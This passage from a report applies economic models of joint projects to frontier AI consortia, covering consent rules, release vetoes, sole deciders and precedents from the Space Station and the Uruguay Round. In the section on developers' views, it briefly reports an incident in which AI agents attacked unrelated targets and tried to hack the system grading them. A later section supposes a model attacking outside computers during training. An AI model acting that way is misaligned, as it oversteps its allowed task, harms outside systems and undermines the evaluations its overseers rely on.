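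Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from another group's scenario, so these percentages are not forecasts. The comparison depends on his assumption that half of the usual safety learning requires only time, not dedicated compute. If that assumption is roughly right, a partner who gets a large testing budget but loses the argument about speed gains much less than it seems. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability findings at once, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the risk it created. Both conditions would also hold for a single project joining all the leading labs, but a project joining two of them would still have to race the third.

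Rivals that fear a common disaster can hold back even without a common rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. The firms race when the danger is low, and they can hold back and wait for safety research to catch up when it is high. In between, either can happen. Because the firms have identical preferences, the model doesn't show whether a firm more worried about disaster could restrain a less worried one.

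### Why partners might fear harm differently

In 2024, the economist Charles Jones studied how much existential risk is worth accepting for economic growth. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) connect his analysis with research on the value of life, in which the risk a person will accept for higher consumption depends on how good life already is compared with death. Two partners could therefore agree about the danger and still prefer different capability levels. A rich state has more to lose and may gain less from extra income, so it has reason to stop earlier than a poor one. Fudenberg and Koh also mention work by Koh and Sanguanmoo on regulating AI firms with different attitudes to risk, but that work leaves out competition.

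Partners may also trust themselves more than they trust others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap" that arises when competitors hold different beliefs about the safety of their own systems. A developer that considers its own methods safer than a rival's has a reason to develop advanced AI first. Fear of harm can therefore raise the capability level it wants for its own project, even though it might be cautious about every other project.

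A partner's position in the race could matter more than its attitude to risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules. A safe choice moved a participant forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Unsafe choices increased the risk of losing everything at the end.

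Fernández Domingos and Han found no evidence that participants' measured risk preferences drove their choices. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind mattered more. The participants were playing a game, so they had little at stake compared with an AI developer, and their unsafe choices endangered only their own winnings. Still, the result is a reason not to treat "cautious" and "bold" as fixed types. A partner that joins a project as the cautious one could become impatient when an outside rival takes the lead.

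How much falling behind matters depends on the size of the winner's advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assigns a payoff of 1 to a country that wins safely and 1 − W to a country that loses safely, where W is that advantage. If W is small, coming second is nearly as good as coming first, and a moratorium can serve a country's own interest.

### Where AI departs from the model

Unlike the partners in Bowen and colleagues' model, AI developers earn money from each AI system while they work on the next. According to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, although the company was still unprofitable. A partner with such income has less reason to rush the next system and more to lose if an accident shuts down the whole business.

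A project can also cause harm before it is finished. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The calculation above counts harm only if the project is finished, so it understates the risk for a partner who thinks training itself is dangerous. That partner would want some of the safety work done before training starts, because waiting until just before release would be too late.

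Another difference is that AI makes further AI research cheaper. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is delegating a growing share of its development work to AI systems. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI. In the model, γ therefore falls as the work proceeds.

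Cheaper research widens the gap between cautious and bold partners. In the example of a partner working alone, halving γ doubles the bold partner's ideal scope from 5 to 10 but raises the cautious partner's only from 3.2 to 4.7, because concern about harm also limits the cautious partner's scope. As the cost keeps falling, the bold partner's ideal grows without limit, while the cautious partner's never passes 12.5. Two partners may therefore agree on scope while research is expensive and discover how differently they regard danger only after its cost falls.

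The model does not include outside rivals, which could either reduce or increase the partners' preferred scope. If pressure from rivals makes partners impatient, it has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Doubling the discount rate r lowers the bold partner's solo ideal from 5 to 2.5 and the cautious partner's from 3.2 to 1.9, so both prefer a smaller project that finishes sooner. An impatient partner would want less safety work for the same reason. But if only the leading AI model earns much, the partners have to keep raising their capability target as rivals advance.

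Rivals also weaken the case for stopping. Gan finds that when one lab slows down, the others slow down by less, so much of the danger remains. A cautious partner that ends a joint project early keeps the reward for the scope already reached, but it gives up all of the extra reward from further work and avoids only part of the extra harm.

Finally, the partners in the model know everything from the start, while AI developers learn about the danger as they go. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), attributes his change of mind to two developments. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them.

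News like this changes how much harm a partner expects. Suppose a partner working alone has reached a scope of 2.5 on the way to 3.2 when an incident persuades it to subtract 0.05Q² for harm instead of 0.02Q². Its ideal scope is now 2.1, so it wants to stop at once. If it had a partner that the incident did not persuade, that partner would only see it trying to leave early. A change of mind based on evidence can look exactly like the drift that Bowen and colleagues derive without new evidence, but better news can reverse only the change of mind.

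Safety work can also become more valuable as models provide better evidence about risks. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models, and that spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a cautious partner might reasonably want the project to reach a certain capability level and then do most of its safety work at that level.

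### Developers' priorities in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

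In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants more safety work at each stage but does not propose a lower final level of capability. He regards a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A partner with these views would resist a permanent ceiling on capability and ask for conditions that apply as capability increases.

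The delay is disputable evidence of Anthropic's priorities. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October to protect the new model from theft. It also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real. But preventing theft also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company with no fear of AI might have done the same.

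The blogger thezvi raises a different objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which is that Anthropic tries to set a good example from the front of the race but encourages others to race by staying there. Amodei acknowledges this tension but thinks the company's record justifies the strategy.

OpenAI made similar choices. On 18 November it said it had paused training some systems and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its internal safety standards, according to Inc. Russia. Both companies were evidently willing to add safety work while still pursuing more capability.

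Their employees disagreed more sharply. Mills reported in Axios on 24 November, citing more than two dozen sources, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Unlike stopping training, keeping a model internal limits its release but not its capabilities. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

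Several employees told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Mills's sources were anonymous and may have been unusually worried, so the report doesn't show how many employees held each view. Still, such disagreement makes it hard to treat a company as one partner with one ideal scope. If such a company joined a shared project, its preferred scope could change when it replaced a chief executive or lost its safety researchers, even if its costs, its stake and the evidence stayed the same.

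## When one partner decides

The simplest way to settle a project's scope is to let one partner choose it. The best-known example in AI is OpenAI's former right to declare, without Microsoft's agreement, that it had built artificial general intelligence. In Bowen and colleagues' model of joint projects, what a sole decider would do depends on whether it can commit to a scope and, if it can't, on which partner is deciding.

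### A decider that can commit

A decider that can commit announces its ideal scope on the first day and gets it (Proposition 4). In the earlier worked case, the project ends at a scope of 10.1 if the low-cost partner decides and 12.0 if the high-cost partner does.

Waiting usually keeps options open, but the decider chooses the scope at once because its preferences will drift, and an early decision holds it to its original plan. A low-cost decider that waited until progress reached 5 would choose a scope of 9.3, and a high-cost decider would choose 13.1. The other partner would expect a scope further from its own ideal and would therefore work less in the early stages.

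Deciding early has no downside in the model because nobody learns anything during the project. But an AI developer that irrevocably fixed a capability target in January could not lower it after an alarming incident in June. A real decision-maker therefore has some reason to wait, but would have to weigh it against the early effort lost by waiting.

A decider that can commit may also accept payment to change its choice. Suppose the low-cost partner decides and the high-cost partner can pay it. The decider's payoff peaks at a scope of 10.1, so going slightly further barely reduces it, while the high-cost partner still gains noticeably. The two would therefore agree on a larger scope in return for a payment. If the high-cost partner is short of cash, it can pay for only part of the increase.

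### A decider that cannot commit

Without commitment, the decider can announce a target, but nobody has to believe it. At each moment the decider chooses whether to finish the project immediately or continue, and the partners base their effort on where they expect it to stop. The outcome now depends on who decides (Proposition 5).

A low-cost decider finishes at its stopping point, 8.7. On the first day it would have preferred 10.1, but both partners know that it will not go that far. The paper's equations imply that this inability to commit lowers the decider's payoff, judged from the start, by about 1% and the high-cost partner's by more than 3%.

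A high-cost decider wants to continue until 16.2, but it needs the low-cost partner's work to get there. Suppose both expect the project to end at 11. The low-cost partner works as usual until then and plans to do nothing afterwards. At 11, the decider can finish and collect its reward, or continue alone. Working alone, it would have wanted a project of only 2.5, so it finishes. It has no reason to finish earlier, because it hasn't reached its own stopping point. The low-cost partner has no reason to plan further work, because it expects the decider to finish at 11.

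The same reasoning would work if both expected the project to end at 10.5 or 11.8, so the model predicts a range of outcomes.

| Who decides | Scope with commitment | Scope without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost partner | 10.1 | 8.7 |
| High-cost partner | 12.0 | 10.1 to 12.0 |

The range is this narrow only because Bowen and colleagues exclude outcomes that both partners would want to change from the start. Below 10.1 both would gain from a larger project, and above 12.0 both would gain from a smaller one. Without that restriction, any scope from 2.5 to 16.2 is possible in this example. Partners who expect the worst of each other could therefore end up with a project far smaller than either wants. The range also depends on how sharply the low-cost partner can cut its effort.

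The equations imply, though the paper doesn't say so, that a low-cost partner unable to commit may do better by letting its partner decide. If the low-cost partner decides, the project ends at 8.7. If its partner decides, the low-cost partner is better off, judged from the start, as long as the project ends below about 11.6. It would later regret giving up the decision, because from 8.7 onwards it would want to finish the project but no longer have the right to.

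All of this assumes that the partners ignore the past. If they cooperate under the threat of a return to selfish behaviour, it no longer matters who decides. Bowen and colleagues find that, when the partners cannot commit, such a project ends as soon as either partner reaches its stopping point under this cooperation. Beyond that point, one partner would stop cooperating, and both would then prefer to finish the project.

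### How a decider loses control

In one case, the high-cost partner holds the formal right to decide throughout, and the project ends at 11. Until progress reaches 8.7, both partners want to continue, so they share effective control. Between 8.7 and 11, the low-cost partner wants to finish but the project continues, so the high-cost partner has effective control. At 11, the high-cost partner ends the project, even though that partner's ideal scope has by then risen above 14. Effective control has passed to the low-cost partner, who wants to finish.

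Bowen and colleagues give the example of a rich country helping a poorer one build a large piece of infrastructure. The poorer country's laws apply, so it can specify when the work is complete, but its choice depends on what the donor is willing to do. A government that hosts an AI project staffed by a foreign developer would be in the same position.

A 2015 version of the paper reached a stronger conclusion. In its abstract, Bowen and colleagues wrote that without commitment the low-cost partner gets its ideal scope whichever partner decides, and so always has "real authority". In the version published in 2019, the low-cost partner still always has effective control at the moment of completion, but if the other partner decides, the project can be completed at different points.

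If the 2015 result were correct, a high-cost partner would gain nothing by bargaining for the decision right in an agreement. Under the published result, holding that right adds between 1.4 and 3.3 units of scope in the worked case, compared with letting the low-cost partner decide. The phrase "effective control at completion" also overstates the low-cost partner's influence, because that partner wants to finish from a scope of 8.7 onward but cannot do so until 12.0.

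The decider's cost matters here only because it affects which partner wants to stop first. In the earlier case where only the high-cost partner fears harm, that partner wants to stop at 6.7 and the low-cost partner at 7.3. A high-cost decider would then finish at 6.7 without anyone's cooperation. For a frontier AI project, this suggests that a cautious partner with the sole right to end training can enforce a low capability level even if it contributes little. The same partner would find it harder to get more safety work done, because somebody has to do it.

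### Giving safety approval to one partner

A cautious decider has one advantage when it asks for more safety work. In Bowen and colleagues' model, a partner's threat to stop working succeeds because the decider would rather finish a smaller project than get nothing. A decider that would rather release no model than an undertested one can refuse approval indefinitely, so the developer has to do the testing or go without a release.

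*Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar 2025) makes a separate case for giving a single decider the power to approve. The paper, which is not about AI, models a committee that must approve or block a policy that may be good or bad. The members all want to approve a good policy and block a bad one, but they differ in how sure they need to be before approving. A lobbyist outside the committee wants approval either way. The lobbyist chooses what evidence to produce and must publish the result. Each member can then investigate further at its own expense before the committee votes.

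Akkar proves that no voting rule does better than leaving the decision to the most demanding member, the one who, deciding alone, would need the most certainty before approving. Under this rule the committee never blocks a good policy, it approves bad ones as rarely as any voting rule allows, and nobody has to pay for an investigation.

Suppose, for example, that the policy is the release of an AI model and the lobbyist is its developer. Everyone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is safe, and the decider needs to be 80% sure to approve the release. The developer's best choice is a test that every safe model passes and a quarter of unsafe models also pass. A pass then leaves the decider exactly 80% sure that the model is safe. A failure proves that it is unsafe.

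If the decider needs to be only 60% sure that a model is safe, the developer can use a test that two thirds of unsafe models pass. If the decider needs to be 95% sure, the test can pass only about 5% of them. Safe models pass in every case, so a stricter decider prevents more unsafe releases without blocking any safe ones. The developer does the extra work because it can't get approval otherwise.

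Akkar shows that a committee vote does no better than letting the strictest member decide, even though several members could investigate and pool what they find. Evidence that satisfies the strictest member also satisfies everyone else, so once they have seen it, nobody investigates further. The developer can therefore use the same test under any voting rule and win approval at least as often. The strictest member already approves every safe model, so any additional approvals must be of unsafe ones.

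The weakest assumption for AI is that the lobbyist can produce any evidence it likes for free. Developers have no test that every safe model is certain to pass, and good tests take time and money. The theorem still holds if the developer has few tests to choose from, provided that one of them is the ideal test for the strictest member. In Akkar's example of what happens otherwise, two members need to be 80% and 60% sure, and the lobbyist has only two tests, neither ideal for the stricter member. If the stricter member decides, the committee blocks 80% of bad policies but also 20% of good ones. If the other member decides, the committee approves every good policy but blocks only a third of bad ones. Letting the stricter member decide may still be worth the loss of some good policies when a release is irreversible and a wrong refusal means only a delay, but that is a judgement about the stakes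 and no longer follows from the theorem.

The lobbyist must also publish whatever its test finds. A developer that tests in private can withhold bad results, so a shared project would need an outside tester or an agreement to disclose every result.

The members in Akkar's model have no reason to block a policy they know to be good. Partners in an AI project might have a reason if they sell competing models or want time to catch up. Mistral, for example, would have mixed motives if it alone could approve the release of the Nemotron base model. Letting the strictest partner decide is a good choice only if that partner is strict about safety. Partners may also disagree about what counts as safe, which Akkar's model does not account for.

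Akkar makes two further assumptions about the voting. Members vote once and simultaneously, whereas a release decision may take several rounds. And where the model allows more than one outcome, he assumes the one the lobbyist likes best, in which members stop investigating because they expect the others to stop too. He acknowledges that members might instead keep investigating because they expect their colleagues to, but leaves that case to future research. A committee of independent safety experts could well keep investigating for that reason.

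The promise that no safe model will ever be blocked does not carry over to AI release decisions, but the incentive probably does. A developer that controls the evidence will supply better evidence to a decision-maker who is hard to convince.

### NASA's last word on the Space Station

The International Space Station, a partnership of the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states, has used a milder form of sole decision for decades. Under NASA and ESA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998), a Multilateral Coordination Board with a representative from each partner coordinates the station's operation. The board is supposed to decide by consensus, but if it can't do so in the time required, NASA's representative, who chairs it, may decide.

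The memorandum limits this power. A partner that disagrees can start formal consultations, and until they end it need not carry out the decision on the parts of the station it provided. The chair cannot settle political disputes, which go only to consultation, and the board's decisions cannot change the partners' rights under the memorandum. A similar rule covers design and assembly, where a partner can appeal a decision by NASA's chair to a committee that the partner and NASA run jointly. Until the appeal ends, NASA may apply the decision to its own hardware, but the partner need not apply it to the hardware it provides. Japan has the same protection in its agreement with NASA, published by the Japanese space agency, JAXA.

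Cline, Finarelli and colleagues (2015) explain in *Structuring Future International Cooperation* that one partner is given the last word because a deadlock could endanger the crew. They had worked on the space station programme for NASA and its partners, and their account runs to 2002. By then, they write, there had "hardly been any instances" of NASA having to decide alone. The ISS Multilateral Coordination Board's *International Space Station Lessons Learned as Applied to Exploration* (2009) also describes such cases as rare, but calls the power essential to keeping the programme going. Ferrazzani and Farand (2014), two European Space Agency officials, go further in *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement*, describing orderly decision-making "without a trace of dispute".

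In early 2001, Russia wanted to fly Dennis Tito, a paying American passenger, to the International Space Station. The other four partners objected that he had not completed the required training, that the crew would be too busy, and that the legal arrangements were inadequate. NASA did not use its power to decide. The ISS Multilateral Coordination Board's *Multilateral Coordination Board (MCB) Meeting of April 24, 2001* (2001) records a unanimous decision to let him fly, on conditions that included more safety training and limited access to the non-Russian parts of the station. NASA could probably not have enforced a refusal without great damage to the partnership, because Tito was travelling on a Russian spacecraft and the station depended heavily on Russia.

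People who helped run the station wrote most of these accounts, and they had reason to stress harmony. Even if NASA rarely used the power, it may have mattered a good deal, because partners who know who will decide a deadlock have reason to compromise first. Ferrazzani and Farand themselves note that its lead role lets the US impose technical specifications on its partners, along with the costs of meeting them.

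The rule had less influence on the station's scope. Around 2001 the United States decided on its own, for budget reasons, to reduce the station's capabilities. Cline and colleagues report that the other partners called the reductions unacceptable. NASA did not need the chair's casting decision to make the cuts, which came from its own budget. NASA also cannot set the station's end date for the other partners. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S.-Russian ISS Commission* reports that every partner except Russia had agreed to operate the station until 2030.

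An AI consortium could copy this procedure, in which the partners seek consensus and the lead partner decides if time runs out. This would be useful if a model behaved dangerously during training and the partners had only hours to decide whether to pause. The protection for dissenters would be harder to copy. A station partner can leave its own laboratory unchanged while the others go ahead, but partners training a single model have no separate part of it to protect. A dissenting partner could only withhold its own chips, data or staff, which might stop the whole project.

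## When all partners must agree

The Space Station partners seek consensus, and NASA can decide if they don't reach it. Many joint projects have no such fallback and require every partner's consent, so any one partner can block a decision. Which partners this rule protects from the others depends on whether they must all consent to stopping or to continuing.

### Proposals and refusals

In Bowen and colleagues' version of unanimity, one of the two partners can propose a scope, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, the partners can keep working and the proposer can try again later, but neither collects a reward until they agree.

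If the partners can commit, an accepted proposal is final. They can then agree on the first day to any scope between their two starting ideals (Proposition 6), which in the worked case is 10.1 to 12.0. As before, this range excludes scopes that both partners would want to change from the start.

The range is the same whoever proposes, even though people who make take-it-or-leave-it offers often have an advantage. Suppose both partners expect to settle on 11. Neither can then do better by proposing something else. If the low-cost partner proposes 10.1, the high-cost partner refuses because it expects to get 11 by waiting. If the high-cost partner proposes 12, the low-cost partner refuses for the same reason.

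The model does not explain why both partners would expect 11 rather than 10.5. In a real project, the expectation might come from an early draft or a published target. EUROPA's goal of more than 400 billion parameters could create such an expectation among its members even if no contract held them to it.

The proposer has no advantage because a refusal does not delay the work, and a new proposal can follow at once. If a consortium could not hire anyone or buy chips until its members had agreed on scope, every refusal would cause delay, and the partner less harmed by waiting would probably get more of what it wanted.

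A lack of vetoes doesn't show that everyone is content. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) simulates proposers and responders who learn from experience under a veto rule. From one setting to another, the share of outcomes that looked like consensus rose from 49% to 60%, while the proposals became slightly harsher. Responders had learned to hold back their vetoes and proposers to ask for more.

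### Consent to stop or consent to continue

If the partners cannot commit, a proposal to finish later has no effect, so the proposer can only suggest finishing now or make no proposal. Bowen and colleagues show that the possible outcomes are then the same as when the high-cost partner decides alone and cannot commit (Proposition 7). In the worked case, they again range from 10.1 to 12.0.

The high-cost partner always wants the larger project, so whenever it is ready to finish, the low-cost partner is ready too. Only the high-cost partner's consent is therefore in doubt. The low-cost partner wants to finish at 8.7 but can't do so alone.

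As when one partner decides alone, the high-cost partner can't hold out for 16.2, because it depends on the low-cost partner's work. A rule requiring consent to stop therefore favours the partner that wants more, up to the point where the other partner would stop working.

Now suppose both partners must agree to *continue*. Either can end the project by refusing, and the low-cost partner does so at its stopping point, 8.7. The outcome is the same as when the low-cost partner decides alone without commitment.

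Both rules require unanimity, and a contract could describe either as "decisions require the consent of all partners". In the worked case, choosing between them matters exactly as much as choosing the sole decider did. A contract that doesn't specify what happens when partners disagree therefore leaves much of the question open.

Bowen and colleagues focus on consent to stop because many international agreements work that way. GATT agreements, for example, needed ratification by member countries to enter into force, so negotiations were not really over until each member had ratified.

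With more partners, both rules give power to a state further from the middle. If seven states must all agree to stop, the state that wants the most can keep the project open, and if all seven must agree to continue, the state that wants the least can end it. Adding an eighth member can widen the gap between those two states' positions but can't narrow it.

### Two consent rules for an AI project

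A shared AI project could adopt a rule of "no release without consent" or "no further training without consent". The training rule requires consent to continue the project, while the release rule requires consent to stop it if release completes the project. Bowen and colleagues discuss neither rule, so what follows applies their reasoning.

A cautious partner typically wants a less capable model and more safety work. The training rule lets it limit capability by ending training once the model is as capable as it will accept. In the earlier calculation where only the low-cost partner feared harm, that partner would end training at 4.7. Under a rule requiring consent to stop, training in the same project would end between 5.5 and 7.0.

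The rule matters much less if the high-cost partner is the cautious one, because the partners then want nearly the same thing. The high-cost partner's stopping point was 6.7, and the two starting ideals were 6.9 and 7.2.

For safety work, the cautious partner needs the release rule, which lets it hold out for more testing just as a partner with sole power of approval can. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board, which reviewed models before deployment, applied a similar idea.

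Each rule can also backfire on the cautious partner. If the training rule covers all further work, a bold partner can use it to end testing early. The partners could avoid this by applying the rule only to training runs and letting any partner continue testing. Under the release rule, a bold partner can withhold consent to release until the model becomes more capable. This tactic works only if training can continue in the meantime, so the cautious partner has good reason to ask for both rules.

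If partners must all agree both to continue training and to release a model, any one of them can end training, and release waits until every partner is satisfied. This protects a cautious partner very well, but a bolder one might pay for years of training and never see a release. Expecting this, the bolder partner might contribute less from the start or decline to join. A cautious partner that wants to influence a leading developer could therefore lose that influence by asking for too many vetoes.

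A veto over release also does not prevent harm during training or from internal use, and it has no further effect once the partners have published the model for anyone to download.

### Comparing the rules

Bowen and colleagues compare rules by the sum of the two partners' payoffs, judged from the start of the project. Their benchmark is a planner who can choose the scope but can't make anyone work harder. The planner's choice always lies between the low-cost partner's ideal scope and the high-cost partner's larger one (Lemma 2), because at either ideal the other partner would gain from a scope closer to their own. In the worked case, the total payoff is highest at a scope of about 11.2.

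The table gives the result of every rule discussed so far. The scopes and losses come from solving the paper's equations for this one example.

| Rule | Scope with commitment | Scope without commitment | Total payoff lost without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost partner decides | 10.1 | 8.7 | About 3% |
| High-cost partner decides | 12.0 | 10.1 to 12.0 | 0.5% or less |
| Both must agree to stop | 10.1 to 12.0 | 10.1 to 12.0 | 0.5% or less |
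| Both must agree to continue | 10.1 to 11.6 | 8.7 | About 3% |

Bowen and colleagues do not analyse binding agreements under a rule of consent to continue. The range in the table assumes that the project ends at a scope of 8.7 if the partners fail to agree. The low-cost partner would refuse any scope above about 11.6 because it prefers 8.7.

A loss of 3% is small, but the partners do not share it equally. If the project ends at 8.7 instead of 11.2, the high-cost partner's payoff falls by about 5% and the low-cost partner's by about 0.5%. The loss also grows as the gap between the partners' effort costs widens. If the high-cost partner's effort cost were four times the other's instead of twice, stopping at the low-cost partner's stopping point would lose about 5% of the total.

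Judged from the start, even the low-cost partner does slightly worse at 8.7 than at 11.2. It might therefore accept a rule that requires both partners to agree before stopping, for the same reason that it might let its partner decide.

These totals count only the partners, but a frontier AI model could also harm or benefit many people who have no vote on its scope. If the main effect on outsiders is danger, the partners' best scope of 11.2 is too large for everyone else, and a rule that ends the project at 8.7 might be better overall. If outsiders mostly benefit, 11.2 is too small.

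### Why give the weaker partner a formal right

Bowen and colleagues suggest that it may be desirable to give formal control to the weaker party, meaning the high-cost partner, either alone or through unanimity. The low-cost partner already has power because it does most of the work and can stop. If it also has formal control, it ends the project when this suits it and ignores what the other partner would have gained from a larger one. Bowen and colleagues note that the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1952 for giving formal authority to the weaker of two unequal parties.

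When the partners can commit, unanimity is the only rule studied that can produce the best scope, because a sole decider picks its own ideal. But if the partners can pay each other freely, any of the rules can produce it. Without commitment, both unanimity and a decision by the high-cost partner can produce the best scope.

But the result shows only that 11.2 is one possible outcome. The partners could equally well end up at 10.1 or 12.0, and nothing in the model makes the middle more likely. In this example that hardly matters, because every scope in the range loses less than about 0.5%, compared with 3% at 8.7.

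The more serious gap is that the range, like the one for a sole decision, is based on the assumption that the partners can avoid outcomes both would want to change. Without that assumption, any scope from 5 to 16.2 satisfies the equations when both must agree to stop. At a scope of 5, about a fifth of the total is lost.

Unanimity has one advantage here over letting the high-cost partner decide alone, which could bring the scope as low as 2.5. If both must agree to stop, the low-cost partner can refuse to finish at 2.5 and carry on by itself until 5, the scope it would want if working alone.

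The argument also assumes that the weaker partner wants the larger project. In a frontier AI project, the partner with little compute might be a government that fears accidents and wants a smaller project than the developer does. Giving the government the sole right to stop would then make the project smaller. That could still be a good idea on safety grounds, but the partners' total payoff would not justify it.

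### The Uruguay Round

Of the GATT rounds, Bowen and colleagues discuss the Uruguay Round most. Members planned to finish it in 1990 but finished in 1994. Every member formally had to consent, yet many developing countries felt they had little control. The paper quotes Preeg's 1995 history of the Round, which cites a Nigerian newspaper's complaint that the GATT belonged to "the rich and powerful". The final agreement was also narrower than some participants had hoped.

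Bowen and colleagues explain this by treating the large trading countries as low-cost partners. These countries contributed more to the negotiations, so they preferred a narrower agreement that they could conclude sooner, and they could credibly threaten to end the talks. The smaller countries could refuse a deal, but they couldn't make the large ones keep negotiating.

Some of this fits well, since the members had to agree to finish and received most of the benefits only when the agreement took effect. The paper adds that larger countries generally ratified a later deal, the Trade Facilitation Agreement, sooner than smaller ones, as one would expect if they were keener to finish. But larger countries also have more officials and lawyers to handle ratification, so they might have ratified sooner even if they were no keener.

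Preeg's account also contains a problem for the theory. The United States pushed hard to launch the Round and wanted it to cover a "far broader sweep" of issues than any earlier one, but in the model, the low-cost partner wants the smaller project from the beginning. American ambitions may have shrunk as the talks went on, which is the direction the model predicts, but this doesn't explain why they were so large at the start.

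The final obstacle fits the model even less well. According to Preeg, the United States and the European Community, the two biggest participants, could not settle their remaining differences over fairly modest tariff cuts. The model covers a large contributor and a small one. Two equally large contributors with equal stakes should want the same scope and have no differences to settle.

The model also doesn't explain the four-year delay, because it assumes that partners know everything and never miss a deadline. The World Trade Organization thinks the delay had some merits, because some negotiations went further than they could have by 1990. The extra time seems to have made the agreement larger in those areas.

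A simpler explanation for the influence of large countries is that smaller countries need access to their markets. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that bargaining power could explain this influence, and present the threat to stop contributing as one possible source of that power. The Round shows that countries can have very unequal influence even when each has a formal veto, but it is weak evidence that differences in effort cost are the reason.

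### Deadlock

In Bowen and colleagues' model, partners who must agree always reach a decision, contrary to the usual complaint about unanimity. Both know each other's preferences, and an unfinished project is worth nothing to either, so each refuses only when it has something better to wait for. Partners in a real project can misjudge each other, and both may refuse as a bluff, each expecting the other to give way.

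A deadlock under the release rule leaves the partners with a finished model that earns nothing, becomes outdated within months and still needs protection from thieves. Under the training rule, a deadlock leaves them with idle chips and staff who may quit.

The difference between the two rules matters more in an emergency. Suppose a model in training starts attacking outside computers, and one partner wants to pause while the other thinks the problem is minor. While they argue, training continues if the partners must agree to stop, but pauses if they must agree to continue. An unnecessary pause wastes money, but it is much easier to recover from than an attack that continues. For this reason alone, a project could sensibly require all partners to agree before abandoning it, while letting any partner order a short pause.

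### Approving before anyone knows who gains

When approval must be unanimous, partners may be able to agree only while nobody knows who will gain. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg, 2024) studies a committee with two factions that must both approve a project. The project costs each faction the same amount but benefits only one, and at first nobody knows which. If news reveals the winner, the losing faction will block the project forever, so the committee can approve it only while both factions still have a good enough chance of gaining.

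In the model, news tends to come sooner if the project favours A, so the longer the factions wait without news, the less likely A is to benefit. A supports the project until its chance of gaining falls below the cost. B becomes more hopeful with time and would like to wait, but it has to approve before A withdraws its support.

Oddly, this can make a worse project more likely to pass. Suppose the factions are patient, A starts with a 60% chance of gaining, and the only news that can arrive is that A has won. If the project costs each faction 0.2, it is worth 0.6 to them together, and Ginzburg's formulas give it a 50% chance of approval. If it costs each of them 0.5, it is worth nothing overall, but its chance of approval is 80%. The higher cost makes A ready to withdraw its support sooner, so B approves sooner, which leaves less time for news that would block the deal.

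Two AI partners could face this problem when deciding whether to build a model for a new market that will mainly help one of them. If each needs the other's consent, they have to agree before trials show whose products will benefit, and they may find it easier to agree on an expensive model than a cheap one.

Ginzburg finds that the committee never approves too soon and often waits too long, so a deadline for approval often helps and a compulsory waiting period never does. Applying this advice to safety would be dangerous, because his model assumes that everyone already knows the project's total value and that waiting reveals only who gains from it. Waiting for a safety test can reveal that an AI model should not be released at all. A consortium might reasonably set a deadline for arguments about dividing the benefits and a minimum period for testing.

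### Vetoes while partners are still learning

Partners often can't tell whether an approach will suit them until they try it. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2010) models a group that repeatedly chooses between a safe option, whose value everyone knows, and a risky one that may be good for some members and bad for others. Members learn how the risky option affects them only while the group is using it. They all start out equally unsure, and those who have had a success know that the risky option is good for them.

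Sharing the decision makes each member less willing to experiment. A member might turn out to be a loser while the winners have enough votes to continue, which Strulovici calls the "loser trap". Or it might turn out to be a winner and see the others vote to go back, which he calls "winner frustration". Because a member may be unable to act on what it learns, learning is worth less to it.

Requiring everyone's consent for the risky option (consent to continue) removes the loser trap, because any loser can end the experiment. But it makes winner frustration worse, because a winner can keep the option only if everyone else wins too. Requiring everyone's consent to return to the safe option (consent to stop) has the opposite effects.

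For example, suppose the risky option yields on average twice as much as the safe one if it is good for a member and nothing if it is bad, and that successes arrive at a rate equal to the discount rate. By Strulovici's formula, someone deciding alone would give up when the chance that the option is good fell to 33%. Solving the same model for two partners who have not yet had a success shows that they would give up at 41% if both must agree to continue and at about 37% if both must agree to stop.

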